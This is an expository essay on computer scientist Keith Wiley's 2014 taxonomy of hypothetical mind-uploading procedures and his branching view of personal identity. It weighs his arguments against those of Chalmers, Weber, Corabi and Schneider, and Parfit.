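# Keith Wiley on mind uploading: his taxonomy of procedures and his theory of branching identity

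## Wiley and his 2014 taxonomy of uploading procedures

Mind uploading means moving a person's mind from the biological brain to another physical system, usually a computer, or continuing it there. Nobody can do it. Whole brain emulation, a related idea, means making a working model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, but it helps to keep them apart. Engineers could in principle test an emulation by comparing its behaviour with that of the brain, but even a perfect match would not obviously settle whether the person has continued in the emulation.

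Keith Wiley, a computer scientist, has written mostly about that further question. After a first degree in psychology, he took his doctorate at the University of New Mexico in 2006, with a dissertation on software for drawing interwoven surfaces. According to The World Transformed, a talk show that interviewed him about his book, he was one of the original members of the Mind Uploading Research Group, an online community dating from the mid-1990s. *Writing*, a list of works on his website, includes an unpublished 1998 novel about a garage hacker who gets uploading to work. He is a fellow of the Brain Preservation Foundation, which promotes better methods of preserving brains, and has been active for years in the Carboncopies Foundation, a volunteer organisation that promotes the philosophy and neuroscience of uploading. Carboncopies at one time introduced him as its communications director,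 and in 2026 its *Meet Our Team* page listed him as a board member.

Wiley's main work on the subject is a short book, *A Taxonomy and Metaphysics of Mind-Uploading* (2014). In it, he first sets out a long catalogue of hypothetical procedures and then argues for a view of what happens to the person in them. Readers can use the catalogue without accepting that view, which his profile at the Brain Preservation Foundation describes as the claim that a mind can split into several descendants, all with "equal primacy" in their claim to the original identity.

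### The main procedures

Two procedures dominate the debate. In gradual replacement, tiny machines replace the neurons inside the head one at a time. Wiley's book calls these machines nanobots, robots that resemble a neuron in scale, structure and function. "Nano" refers to the precision of their parts, not their size. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) described a device that attaches itself to a single neuron, learns to simulate its behaviour and connections, and replaces it once the simulation is good enough. The procedure is then repeated on other neurons until no biological ones remain.

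Scan-and-copy works on a brain that has stopped functioning. Technicians preserve the brain, either by cooling it into a glass-like state or by infusing it with plastic, then cut it into thin slices and image each slice. They work out the three-dimensional wiring from the images, build a matching emulation or artificial brain, and switch it on.

Wiley and the neuroscientist Randal Koene, who founded Carboncopies, later described instantaneous replacement, a procedure that nobody expects to carry out, in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2016). Billions of devices enter the brain, and each settles beside one neuron and monitors it. A master switch then transfers every neuron's function to its device at the same moment. So that the three procedures would differ only in their route, Wiley and Koene assumed that all of them produce the same artificial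 brain, identical down to the last atom.

Destructive uploading destroys the original brain. Nondestructive uploading leaves it alive and working, so that afterwards two people remember the same life.

Whether an upload would have any experiences is a separate dispute. Biological theorists of consciousness hold that only living tissue can be conscious, while functionalists, with whom Chalmers sides, hold that the right causal organisation is enough in any material. Wiley supposes that the upload works and is a conscious person, and asks whether it is the same person who was uploaded.

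### Identity and survival

In this literature, personal identity is what makes a later person the same person as an earlier one. Exact resemblance is not enough. Chalmers gives the example of a perfect twin, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of himself. The twin has all his qualities but is a different person, since killing the twin would leave Chalmers alive.

Wiley and Koene distinguish identity from survival, which gives four possible verdicts on a destructive procedure. A person might keep their identity and survive, lose their identity and die, keep their identity but die, or lose their identity but survive. Wiley and Koene set aside the third as bizarre but take the fourth seriously. Their example of it goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. A middle-aged man remembers his childhood, and the old man he becomes remembers middle age but not childhood. If identity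 consists in overlapping mental states, the old man may have none of the child's identity left, yet nobody thinks the child died. Surgeons sometimes remove half of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy, and doctors and family then say that the patient survived, not that the patient half survived. Wiley and Koene therefore allow identity to come in degrees but treat survival as all or nothing.

The distinction is reasonable, but they make little use of it. When they discuss particular procedures, they mostly write of "identity preservation or survival" as a pair and apply the same verdict to both.

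*Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* (Wiley, 2023) lists the main competing theories of identity. On the body view, a person is a particular body or collection of matter. On the nonbranching psychological view, which philosophers usually trace to John Locke, a later person is the same as an earlier one if memories and other mental links connect them and no other candidate has those links. On Robert Nozick's closest-continuer view, a person continues as whichever later candidate is most similar to them. On the spatio-temporal view, which Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider have applied to uploading, a person must follow an unbroken path through space and time, as physical objects do. On the branching view, which Wiley shares with Michael Cerullo, one person can continue as several later people, each with an equal claim to be that person.

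Under some of these theories, whether an upload is the original person can depend on the details of the procedure, which is a good reason to want a careful list of procedures. Chalmers points out, for example, that a closest-continuer theorist will probably say that the upload is the original person if the procedure destroyed the brain, but not if the brain survived.

### How the taxonomy works

Wiley set out his taxonomy in chapter 3 of the book and returned to it in chapter 9, where he applied his own metaphysics to the most important scenarios. He included procedures even if they work only as thought experiments. He also tried to use neutral terms, and wrote of the biological brain and the upload because he thought the words "original" and "copy" had "biased connotations". He was less careful at first with "transfer", a word that he and Koene largely gave up in 2016 because it suggests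 that a mind travels through space.

The taxonomy is a tree of numbered scenarios, with each further digit marking a finer distinction. Two years after the book, Wiley and Koene described entry 1.1.1.1.1 as concerning the rate of gradual replacement. Working around the clock, the devices would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second to finish in 100 days, or a million every second to finish in one day. (Both schedules come to about 86 billion neurons, a common estimate for the human brain.) A procedure that people picture as slow would therefore have to replace neurons very quickly to finish in a time a patient could tolerate. More importantly, the entry makes "gradual" a matter of degree, with one neuron an hour near one end of the scale, instantaneous replacement at the other, and no obvious dividing line between them.

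Entry 1.1.1.1.2 does the same for distance. A device cannot occupy the space of the neuron it replaces, so it sits next to it, with their centres some 10 to 100 microns apart. At the handover the neuron's function stops in one place and starts in another without crossing the gap. Wiley and Koene report that these jumps add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres over the whole brain, which is correct, since 86 billion neurons give a total of roughly 860 to 8,600 kilometres. When Wiley repeated the point in 2019 he gave the total as only tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is about a hundred times too low for the distances and the neuron count he cited there. The error does not weaken his argument, since a larger total supports it better. It is unclear whether the total means anything, however, because no single function moves further than the width of a hair. The entry does establish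 that even replacement inside the head involves some displacement, and that distance, like speed, is a matter of degree.

The scenarios under 1.1.2 are nondestructive versions of in-place replacement, in which a duplicate is created while the biological brain remains unharmed. Wiley and Koene do not explain the mechanics, but their account of the devices suggests a possible method. Each device learns its neuron's behaviour by observing it, which does not require disconnecting the neuron afterwards. Chalmers likewise allows that the neuron-by-neuron method might in principle be nondestructive. People often object to scan-and-copy because it could leave two claimants to one identity. If in-place replacement could do so too, the possibility of a duplicate cannot be what distinguishes the two procedures. In the taxonomy's tree, the nondestructive entry divides from the entries on rate and distance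 two levels higher up, so Wiley seems to have treated the fate of the brain as a more basic difference than how fast or how far its functions move.

Another case in the book extends a thought experiment that Derek Parfit made famous, in which surgeons separate the two halves of a brain and keep each alive in its own body. In Wiley's version, the missing half of each is then grown or uploaded, which gives two complete brains, each half old and half new. In ordinary nondestructive uploading, one claimant to the original identity has the old brain and the other has none of it, and it is easy to let that difference decide between them. In the split case, neither claimant has that advantage.

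In his doctoral thesis at the University of Pretoria, *A Critical Enquiry into the Metaphysics for Mind Uploading*, Paul Warby (2021) condensed the taxonomy to a grid of four types: gradual or scan-and-copy, each either destructive or nondestructive. The grid is convenient but loses most of what is distinctive in the original, including rate and distance. Warby also describes scan-and-copy as an immediate replication of the mind, whereas in Wiley's own later accounts the brain lies inert between preservation and restart. A Goodreads reviewer of Wiley's book complained that the scenarios are all variations on familiar patterns such as gradual replacement, teleportation and scanning. That seems true, but much of the value is in the variations, because a philosopher who accepts one scenario and rejects a similar one has to explain what changed between them.

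### Four kinds of discontinuity

In *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, Wiley (2019) compared procedures more compactly than in the book, distinguishing four ways in which an upload might be discontinuous with the brain. A procedure is discontinuous in space if it builds the upload in a new location. It is discontinuous in matter if the whole upload consists of new material before neural processing resumes. It is discontinuous in time if neural activity enters stasis for a period, and in function if that activity stops everywhere and then restarts from scratch.

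He applied the test to scan-and-copy, gradual replacement, cryonics (preserving a body or brain at very low temperature to revive it later) and two kinds of teleportation. One kind transmits only the body's pattern and rebuilds the body from new matter at the destination, while the other transmits the matter itself.

| Procedure | Space | Matter | Time | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan-and-copy | Break | Break | Break | Break |
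| Gradual replacement | None at first sight | None | None | None |
| Cryonics | None | None | Break | Break |
| Teleportation of the pattern | Break | Break | None | None |
| Teleportation of the matter | Break | None | None | None |

The table is most useful against a blanket rejection of scan-and-copy. Someone who thinks the procedure kills can blame any of four possible causes, but each choice has consequences for other procedures. If the pause in brain activity is fatal, then cryonics is fatal too, even though the patient wakes with the same brain in the same skull. A critic who blames the new matter can accept cryonics but must reject teleportation of the pattern, in which the person's thoughts need not be interrupted. A critic who blames the change of place must reject even the matter beam, which delivers all the original atoms. A critic may reply that only the combination of breaks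 is fatal. The table does not exclude that answer, but the critic must then explain why breaks that are harmless separately would kill together.

The entries for time and function agree in every row, so the five cases test three differences, not four. A case that separated the two would be useful, perhaps a teleporter that sent a person a century ahead without halting their brain processes, but Wiley does not apply the test to one.

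The entry for gradual replacement under space is also inconsistent. Wiley first writes that the procedure has none of the four discontinuities, but a few paragraphs later he insists that it does jump in space, for the reason given under entry 1.1.1.1.2. The first statement is best read as the popular picture and the second as his correction. By the same reasoning, one might add a discontinuity in matter, because each device replaces its neuron all at once. The answer depends largely on whether one looks at a single cell or the whole brain, and the test does not settle which scale is right.

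Wiley's list does not include instantaneous replacement, but under his definitions it is pattern teleportation over a very short distance. New matter takes over everywhere at once, a few tens of microns from the old, and processing never pauses. This classification helps to explain why Wiley and Koene had used instantaneous replacement as an intermediate case when they argued that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy should be judged the same way.

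### Chalmers's and Bamford's classifications

Chalmers had already classified uploading in two ways in a 2010 paper, excerpted in his 2014 chapter. By timing, uploading may be gradual, instant (scanning and activation at once) or delayed (scanning now, activation later). By its treatment of the original, it may be destructive, nondestructive or reconstructive, which means that someone rebuilds the mind from records. The reconstructive category fits a little awkwardly with the other two, since it concerns where the information comes from and not what happens to the brain. But it includes a case that Wiley's four discontinuities cannot distinguish from scan-and-copy. A person rebuilt from diaries and video would also appear in a new place and in new matter, after a stop and a gap in time. The two cases differ in how much of the person the information captures, which is surely the first thing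 anyone would ask about.

Chalmers's version of gradual uploading also separates two ideas that Wiley's phrase "gradual in-place replacement" combines. The device at each neuron might leave only a receiver and transmitter in the head and send the processing by radio to a computer. This procedure is gradual but not in place, because each neuron's work moves outside the head. Anyone who trusts gradual replacement because nothing seems to move would have to decide whether to trust this version too, and Wiley's scale of distances is the natural tool for framing that question.

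Sim Bamford (2012), in *A Framework for Approaches to Transfer of a Mind's Substrate*, came to the subject from engineering. He had worked on an electronic substitute for a small circuit in a rat's cerebellum, which let an anaesthetised rat learn a conditioned response that it otherwise could not have. He classified approaches along two axes, based on how information gets from the person to the new system. An approach is on-line if the artificial system runs alongside the brain for a time, and off-line if someone collects the data first and builds the system later. It is bottom-up if it works from small parts such as neurons and synapses, and top-down if it works from the behaviour of the whole person.

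Gradual replacement is then on-line and bottom-up, reconstruction from a scan is off-line and bottom-up, and reconstruction from recorded behaviour is off-line and top-down. No existing proposal was both on-line and top-down, so Bamford invented one. In his proposal, a robot with a human form and a brain-like control system starts in a childlike state and lives beside one particular person. Since this alone would make the robot only a friend or a helper, Bamford suggested drawing the two closer by coupling their reward systems, so that each feels the other's successes, or by making the robot an exoskeleton that the person wears. He did not claim that this could work or that anyone should want it. The framework helped him find the idea by exposing a gap that a list of known procedures would not have shown.

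Bamford's axes also fail to separate a scan that destroys the brain from one that spares it, although that difference determines how many people there are at the end. This troubled him less than it would trouble Wiley, because he held that identity has no objective reality. He cared about how well a procedure could support the belief, in the new individual and in society, that the person had continued. By that standard, being able to watch the process may matter a good deal. John Danaher, who laid out Bamford's scheme as a two-by-two matrix in *How Many Methods of Mind-Uploading?*, a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, felt more inclined to accept an upload's claim to be the same person after gradual replacement, partly because that method allows constant checking. Wiley and Koene would class this as an engineering advantage. They assume from the outset that every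 procedure has worked perfectly, so the checks would find nothing to correct.

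## The case that scan-and-copy preserves a person as well as gradual replacement, 2014 to 2019

Many people who think about uploading trust gradual replacement and distrust scan-and-copy. In 2016, in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Wiley and Koene restated this attitude as the "detractor claim". According to the claim, slow replacement inside the head preserves a person's identity, so the person survives, whereas destructive scan-and-copy creates a new identity and the person dies. The detractor says this even if scan-and-copy works perfectly and yields exactly the same physical brain as gradual replacement, with the same memories and behaviour.

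Under that assumption, the detractor cannot appeal to scanning errors or to detail lost in the slicing, and no examination of the finished brain could settle the remaining disagreement.

Wiley and Koene argue in two steps that scan-and-copy is equivalent to slow replacement. They argue first that scan-and-copy is equivalent to instantaneous replacement, because distance should not matter, and then that instantaneous replacement is equivalent to slow replacement, because speed should not matter. Chalmers had already made the argument about speed by imagining the procedure shortened from years to hours, minutes and finally an instant. Wiley and Koene added the argument about distance.

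### Distance and speed

Suppose technicians freeze a brain for scanning at the moment when they would otherwise have thrown the master switch. Either way, one artificial brain takes over from one biological brain. In scan-and-copy, the new brain may be a few metres away or on another planet. In instantaneous replacement, each device is still a small distance from the neuron beside it. A detractor therefore cannot object that only scan-and-copy moves a person's mental functions, and has to argue that a person survives a short move but not a long one.

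Wiley added in 2019 that people keep their identity when they wake up in a different room, or put on virtual reality goggles and seem to be somewhere else. These cases show that a person need not be aware of following a continuous path, but not that the path can have gaps, since the sleeper's body still moved continuously between the rooms.

The comparison of instantaneous with slow replacement has the same form, but uses neurons per second instead of metres. Wiley had already pointed out in his taxonomy that a procedure must replace thousands of neurons every second to finish in a tolerable time, since replacing one per second would take about 2,700 years. A detractor who trusts gradual replacement therefore has to say how much faster it could go before the patient died.

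### Cutoffs, blends and heaps

One possible answer is that there is a sharp cutoff. The person survives up to some exact rate or distance, and just beyond it someone else wakes up, even though the resulting brain is identical down to the atom. Wiley and Koene see no reason to put the cutoff in any particular place. They also find it suspicious that people call distances safe when they are too small to notice and unsafe when they are the size of a room, since aliens much smaller or larger than humans might draw the line elsewhere.

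The alternative is a blend, in which the upload is, say, 80 percent the original person and 20 percent somebody new. Wiley and Koene object that nobody can say where the blending would begin and end, and that two brains identical in every atom would contain different mixtures of identity. They also ask what it could mean to create a fraction of a new identity. This last objection seems the strongest. They accept that identity can fade gradually over a lifetime, but a new person who only partly exists is much harder to make sense of.

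They mention a third option but do not offer it to the detractor. Parfit considered similar spectra and concluded that it may be an empty question whether the person at some intermediate point is the original. A detractor could say that the two ends are clear cases and that the question has no answer for cases in the middle.

This resembles the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Small, harmless steps can add up to a real difference, so perhaps they do in uploading too. Wiley and Koene reply that everyone agrees that a heap differs from a single grain, and the puzzle is only where the change occurs. In uploading, people disagree about whether the start and end differ at all. Wiley and Koene are right about this disagreement. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers on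 teleportation into new matter, in which 38 percent accepted or leaned towards survival and 31 percent death.

But the reply also implies that the harmless-looking steps in the spectra are poor evidence that the ends are alike, because the steps would look just as harmless if the ends differed. Anyone with a separate reason to think the ends differ still faces the paradox of the heap, but people accept that a heap of sand differs from a single grain without being able to say where the heap begins.

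The argument therefore rests largely on simplicity. Wiley and Koene say that a link between identity and speed or distance would be an extra property with no detectable effect, so the default should be that no such link exists. This is reasonable up to a point, but no measurement could confirm that an upload has kept its identity either. A strict demand for detectable effects counts against any claim that an upload is or is not the original person, including Wiley and Koene's.

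Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that either both procedures preserve the person or neither does. Someone could accept every step and conclude that gradual replacement kills too. Wiley and Koene say so plainly, and give separate reasons to think both procedures succeed. They point to analogies: bodies, waves and buildings under long renovation persist while their matter changes, and people speak of one book although it has many copies. A pessimist can reject these analogies without contradiction.

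### Identical brains with different histories

A detractor can also reply that two identical brains may have different pasts, and that identity may depend on the past. Weber (2025), in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, objected that Wiley and Koene seem to treat identity over time as fixed entirely by what the earlier and later things are like in themselves. He finds this highly implausible, because a future person with no causal connection to him would not be him, however closely that person resembled him. Wiley and Koene can accept the example, since a scan causally connects the new brain to the old one, but they need an argument that this kind of connection is enough.

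In a 2012 article, Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider objected that an uploaded person would have to reach the computer without passing through the space in between. They returned to the point in a chapter of *The Mind-Technology Problem*, edited by Clowes, Gärtner and Hipólito (2021), where Fernando is scanned in Siena and supposedly continues in a computer in Washington. They argue that only information travels between the two cities, and that large physical objects do not jump in this way. In their view, a person is a concrete particular, an individual thing like a certain chair or dog, and not a pattern that could have many instances.

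Wiley and Koene cite Corabi and Schneider as an example of the attitude they are attacking, but they are a poor example. As Clowes and Gärtner report in another chapter of the 2021 volume, Corabi and Schneider had argued by 2014 that gradual destructive uploading fails too, because there is still a "dramatic moment" when the computer takes over each replaced part. They therefore hold that neither procedure preserves the person, and the micron-sized jumps that Wiley and Koene emphasise would only support that position.

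Wiley had already answered Schneider in March 2014, after she discussed the film *Her* in the *New York Times*. In *Response to Susan Schneider's The Philosophy of 'Her'* (Wiley, 2014), he granted that physical objects follow continuous paths but denied that a mind is a physical object. He takes it to be information, a changing pattern that a brain embodies. He compared it to recorded sound. A record stores a sound's duration as the length of a groove, and a player turns the groove back into sound. He argued that a mind could similarly be taken out of time and returned to it. He also imagined someone copying a half-finished chess game onto two new boards and clearing the first one. He argued that both new games would have an equal claim to be the original.

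Chess supports part of his case. A game adjourned overnight is still the same game when it resumes, even if the players set up the position again from a written record with new pieces. But two pairs of players who happen to make the same moves in different cities have played two games, so a game cannot be just a sequence of board states, as Wiley suggests it is. A writer at Conscious Entities, a blog on the philosophy of mind, made a similar objection to the 2016 argument, comparing a person to one particular playing of a computer game. An adjourned game probably remains the same game because the rules and the players treat it as the same, and it is not obvious that a person's survival could depend on such a convention.

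Clowes and Gärtner try to meet the demand for continuity instead of rejecting it. They start from Andy Clark and David Chalmers's extended mind theory, which holds that a notebook or phone can be part of someone's mind if the person constantly relies on it and trusts it. On this view, people who keep their memories and plans in digital tools for decades are already partly uploaded, with no scan and no sudden jump. Schneider and Corabi reply that such tools hold only peripheral information, and that the parts of the brain that produce consciousness stay where they are.

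This reply seems right. Clowes and Gärtner's example is Theseia, whose digital systems carry on after her body dies. They admit that the break at her death looks dramatic, but they compare it to a caterpillar's breakdown inside the chrysalis, after which the butterfly still counts as the same animal. Unlike the caterpillar's body, which supplies the material for the butterfly, Theseia's brain supplies none for the software that outlasts her. Their proposal also differs greatly from replacing neurons one by one, where devices would take over the regions responsible for consciousness along with everything else.

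### Selective optimism

Weber gives the fullest defence of the position that Wiley and Koene call a fallacy. He calls it selective optimism, the view that a person can survive gradual replacement but not instantaneous replacement or scan-and-copy. (Eric Olson, another philosopher, had doubted in 2017 that anyone thought gradual uploading possible and all-at-once uploading impossible.) Weber bases the difference on immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones. A rock, for example, exists today because it existed yesterday. If one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled and someone reassembled all the original matter, the result would be a replica, because the statue's earlier states would not have caused it in the right way.

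A replacement part can join this process, and so become an old part, after working within the whole for a while. This is why a car survives years of repairs, but not having mechanics discard every part in one day and build the same model from new ones. In Weber's toy model, an object has 100 parts, and a new part needs three units of time to become an old one. With one replacement per unit of time, 97 percent of the working parts are old after ten units. With five replacements per unit, 85 percent are old, and with ten, 70 percent. If all the parts change at once, none are old.

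In these examples, the share of new parts equals the time a part needs to settle in divided by the length of the whole procedure. The model therefore favours slow replacement less than it seems to. If an artificial neuron becomes part of the brain after a tenth of a second, a ten-second procedure would score 99 percent. If settling in takes a month, even a 100-day procedure would score only 70 percent. Weber gives no settling time for a brain, so his account separates instantaneous from very slow replacement but offers little basis for judging the speeds between.

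Weber's account of the instantaneous case is also open to doubt. He says that the new silicon neurons alone cause the first state of the new brain. But each device has its settings only because it monitored a biological neuron, so the old brain did shape the new one. He would presumably answer that this is one object acting on another. The main theories disagree about whether that is enough to preserve the person. On the narrow psychological view, a person's later mental states must come from the earlier ones through a continuing brain. On the wide view, any cause will do, so there is no reason in principle to prefer gradual replacement. Weber thinks the narrow view is arguably the standard one.

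Weber admits that selective optimism brings back the choice between a sharp cutoff and borderline cases. He guesses that a person survives completely above some threshold of immanent causation, and that the threshold is vague. But anyone who thinks that a car survives repairs but not wholesale substitution already has this problem. Weber therefore turns the argument from simplicity against Wiley and Koene, who now have to explain why people differ from other objects. He claims only that preferring gradual replacement is not irrational, which is enough to answer the charge of fallacy. He does not claim to have proved that gradual replacement works.

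Chalmers has the same preference without holding the detractor claim. He instinctively leans towards optimism about destructive uploading, but he is unsure and would hesitate to undergo it. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, and calls it the safest kind. This preference makes sense under uncertainty, because gradual replacement counts as survival on more of the theories that might be true. He also suggests that a pessimist about instant uploading should say that intermediate systems, partly old and partly new, are vital to passing identity along. Weber's account of how new parts become old ones explains how they might do this.

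### Whether a mind can stop and start again

The 2016 comparison of scan-and-copy with instantaneous replacement dealt with distance but little with interruption. Instantaneous replacement never halts the brain's activity, whereas scan-and-copy halts it for as long as the brain is preserved. The writer at Conscious Entities considered this the real objection, because artificial neurons can join a process that is already running, but a scanned brain has to be stopped, converted to data and started again. Wiley and Koene had mostly just doubted that a stream of consciousness exists or that the speed of replacement could break it.

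Wiley addressed the objection in 2019. If the stream means a flow of waking thoughts, as William James originally meant it, then sleep, fainting and general anaesthesia often interrupt it. Defenders of the objection usually answer that some underlying neural activity continues throughout. Wiley's counterexamples are people who have survived extreme cold. He cites a 2000 report in *The Lancet* by Gilbert and colleagues, which describes a patient whom doctors revived from a body temperature of 13.7°C after circulation had stopped. Since neural activity effectively stops at about 21°C, he argues, such patients have none, yet nobody regards them as replacements for people who died.

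The physiology is less secure than Wiley makes it sound. He takes the figure of 21°C from a paper on the cryoloop, a laboratory method for switching off brain tissue by cooling it, not from a study of drowning victims. He cites no recording of the 13.7°C patient's brain activity, and seems to infer from the temperature that the brain was inactive. He also says the supporting research concerns patients whom doctors cool after a cardiac emergency, but that treatment usually lowers the temperature by only a few degrees.

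Planned surgery provides better evidence, because surgeons sometimes cool patients much further and stop the circulation. The papers Wiley cites include one by Mizrahi and colleagues (1989) on electrical silence in the brain during cooled heart surgery, and one by Percy and colleagues (2009) reporting that patients kept their cognitive abilities after deep cooling. Electrical silence means that the electrodes detect nothing, though some cells could still be active.

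Wiley replies that if some undetectable activity keeps the stream going at 13°C, there must be a lower temperature, say 12°C, at which it stops. A patient revived from that temperature with every memory intact would then be a copy. Wiley doubts that anyone who believes in the stream would read the medical chart and call the patient a copy.

At most, though, these patients show that a person can survive a stop in brain activity. They woke with the same neurons in the same skull, so they had only two of Wiley's four discontinuities, those in time and function, and not those in space or matter. Weber could accept all of them as survivors, because a cold brain still exists as an object and its earlier structure explains its later activity. The writer at Conscious Entities also wondered whether having the same neurons helps to preserve identity across the stoppage. The cases don't count against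 Chalmers's view either. He treats continuous consciousness as a strong reason to believe that someone has survived, and he compares reviving a preserved brain to waking from a long coma. The cases make it hard to reject scan-and-copy merely because it involves a pause, but they don't show whether anyone survives the replacement of the whole brain at once.

Wiley also uses the story of Alice and Bob to argue against the stream. In the story, 12°C really is the fatal threshold. A hospital revives Alice, apparently from below it, and Bob, apparently from 13°C. Alice lives as an officially certified copy and believes that her memories from before the accident belong to a different person. Decades later, somebody finds that both measurements were wrong. Alice had fallen only to 13°C and Bob to 12°C, so Bob was the copy, and nobody, including Bob, had noticed. Wiley concludes that we can do without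 a property that affects people only through their belief in it.

The story shows that the supposed fact would be undetectable in ordinary life, which is awkward for believers in the stream, but it doesn't rule out such a fact. If a thief replaced a painting with a perfect forgery and nobody ever found out, the painting on the wall would still not be the original.

Alice's case is also a problem for Wiley's alternative to the stream, a person's present memory of themselves as someone with a cohesive identity. She has all her memories but sincerely denies that the early ones are hers. If her denial matters, she has lost part of her identity because of a clerical error. If having the memories is enough, whatever she believes about them, then she can be wrong about who she is, yet Wiley says he rejects theories that contradict people's first-person point of view.

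## Copies and branching identity, from the book to the 2023 paper

The hardest case for Wiley is the nondestructive uploading of someone who stays awake throughout. A woman lies in a scanner, then gets up and goes home in her original body. In another room, an upload with all her memories is also ready to go home. Most people would say that the later person with the original body (B) is the person from before the procedure (P), and that the later person in the upload (U) is only a copy.

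Wiley's answer since the 2014 book has been that B and U have equal primacy, meaning that both were P and neither has the better claim to P's identity. He accepts that one body is older and is willing to call the newer one a physical copy. But in the 2023 paper, he compares what happens to the person to mitosis, in which one cell becomes two and neither is the original.

### The rival theories

In a playful essay, *The Obligatory Mind Uploading Blockchain Crossover*, Wiley (2017) imagined a woman who rejects every standard theory of identity, including his, before she uploads. She rejects the body view mainly because she thinks physical processes in the brain produce the mind, whichever atoms carry them out. Another reason is Parfit's divided-brain case, in which two transplant patients each have half of the original brain, so the amount of original brain cannot determine which of them is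 the original person.

A body theorist could say that neither of them is. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) included a non-branching clause in both the physical and the psychological theories, under which a later person is the same as an earlier one only if the continuity between them has not split. In *Non-branching personal persistence*, Gustafsson (2018) argues that such theories need this clause but that earlier wordings of it are inadequate.

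The clause also has an odd result. If one transplant succeeds and the surgeons destroy the other half, nearly everyone will agree that the person has survived. If the second transplant succeeds too, the clause implies that neither patient is that person, although nothing about the first patient has changed. Cerullo, whose version of branching identity appeared in 2015, imagined putting the second half into cold storage. It is hard to believe that the first patient would stop being the original person on the day doctors revived the stored half. I think this is the best argument for branching identity. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini points out that the full operation is physiologically impossible, because half a brain cannot control a whole body. But two uploads made from one scan would raise the same question.

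The woman in the essay rejects simple memory theories because of Reid's story of an old man who has forgotten his childhood. The man is a general who remembers being a brave young officer. As an officer he still remembered being flogged as a boy, but he no longer does. If memory makes identity, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. Parfit repairs the theory with overlapping chains of memory. Most people remember some of yesterday, and yesterday they remembered some of the day before, so a chain can connect the general to the boy. Parfit also adds other links, such as intentions that people later carry out and traits that they keep. Reid's story therefore counts against Locke's original theory but not against Parfit's.

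Wiley objects that closest-continuer theory makes a person's identity depend on somebody else. A traveller who stepped out of a teleporter on Mars would have to find out whether the old body had survived on Earth to know whether she was the original. The theory also gives no clear answer if the machine destroys the old body slightly late.

Having run out of theories, the woman decides that identity must go to one descendant at random. She becomes two women, Barbara and Betty. A coin toss could decide which of them takes over the original woman's life and contracts and which starts afresh, perhaps with half the money and therapy. The result needs a trustworthy record, so Wiley proposes a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can alter afterwards. The computers that compete to add the next block of records receive equal numbers of two reports, one naming Barbara as the winner and one naming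 Betty. The report in the first completed block becomes permanent, and each woman gets a cryptographic key to prove her status.

The joke's serious point is that Betty would remember the woman's life as vividly as Barbara does, and an entry in a ledger could not change that. But this is a problem only for people who insist that exactly one descendant is the original. The woman wants at most one original, which allows for there being none, and Wiley does not consider that possibility in the essay.

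### The argument from experience

The 2023 paper mainly attacks one popular argument. People tell P that she will not experience a shift to the upload and will go on looking out of the same eyes. Wiley objects that the word "you" in such a prediction already refers to B, so the people making it have decided in advance whose experience will count as evidence. Put neutrally, B will see the world from the old body and U from the new one, and nobody has yet given a reason to trust B's view of the matter over U's.

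This objection is correct, but it only defeats a bad argument for the popular conclusion. It doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Someone might instead favour B because B has the original brain. Wiley calls switching to that reason moving the goalposts, which it would be if the debate were only about the stream of consciousness. But P wants to know what will happen to her, and a body theorist may never have relied on the stream of consciousness.

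Wiley then extends his 2019 examples of waking in a different room and wearing virtual reality goggles. Someone carried asleep into an identical room wakes up believing she has not moved. Virtual reality can make people who are awake feel that they have a different body. Nobody thinks any of these people has died and left a copy behind.

He also reverses the usual scenery by imagining that technicians put U in a room that looks exactly like the scanning room and give B a headset that suddenly shows a new place. U's visual experience is now continuous while B's is interrupted, so anyone who judged by visual continuity would have to call B the copy.

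Wiley concludes from this that neither person will know which one they are. This is too strong as a general claim, since B and U could ask the staff or have their bodies examined. But his argument requires only that they couldn't tell from experience alone, which would be true in a carefully staged case. The conclusion is in tension with his 2017 complaint that the traveller on Mars might not know her own identity. He could answer that B and U both know they were P, and are ignorant only of which body they have.

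That leaves the inner flow of thought, in which P's last thought before the branch leads to one next thought in B and another in U. Wiley argues that the two sequences are equally continuous, and that his opponents already conceded this when they admitted that U would feel like P.

Wiley's opponents have conceded less than he thinks. Parfit describes a climber who is knocked unconscious in a fall. His companion shouted something just before the fall and later tells him what it was. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but he does not remember it, because his impression comes from the companion's story. An opponent can likewise say that U's thoughts seem to follow from P's but reached her in the wrong way.

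The narrow psychological view requires psychological continuity to be caused by a continuing brain, which rules out a scanner. Wiley takes for granted the wide view, which allows one. When a reviewer objected that U's memory of standing at the Grand Canyon would be false because U's eyes were never there, Wiley replied that P's body had also long since replaced the molecules that caught the light. This answers a concern about particular atoms but leaves the requirement of a continuing brain unaddressed. Parfit has a better reply, comparing psychological continuity with an abnormal cause to artificial eyes that give a blind person reliable visual experiences. He argues that these experiences are just as good as seeing, even if we refuse to call them that.

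### Whether a person is a type

Wiley's positive account begins with the distinction between types and tokens. Beethoven's Fifth Symphony is a type, and its thousands of scores and recordings are tokens of it. Someone who writes out a new score adds a token without making a second symphony. Similarly, Wiley says, the pattern of P's mind and memories up to the scan is a type, and uploading gives it a second token. Once B and U have different experiences, they become tokens of different types with a shared history.

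The philosopher Mark Walker had defended a similar view in *Personal Identity and Uploading*. He imagines aliens who offer a choice between a lost Shakespeare play in the author's own hand, with the last two pages missing, and a complete copy by an assistant. Most people would take the copy, because they care more about the play than the paper. He then imagines that you will have a severe stroke tonight unless the aliens replace you with a healthy replica. Walker accepts that uploading preserves type identity but loses token identity, and he argues that the exchange may be worth making. Wiley is less willing to count the loss of the token as a loss to the person.

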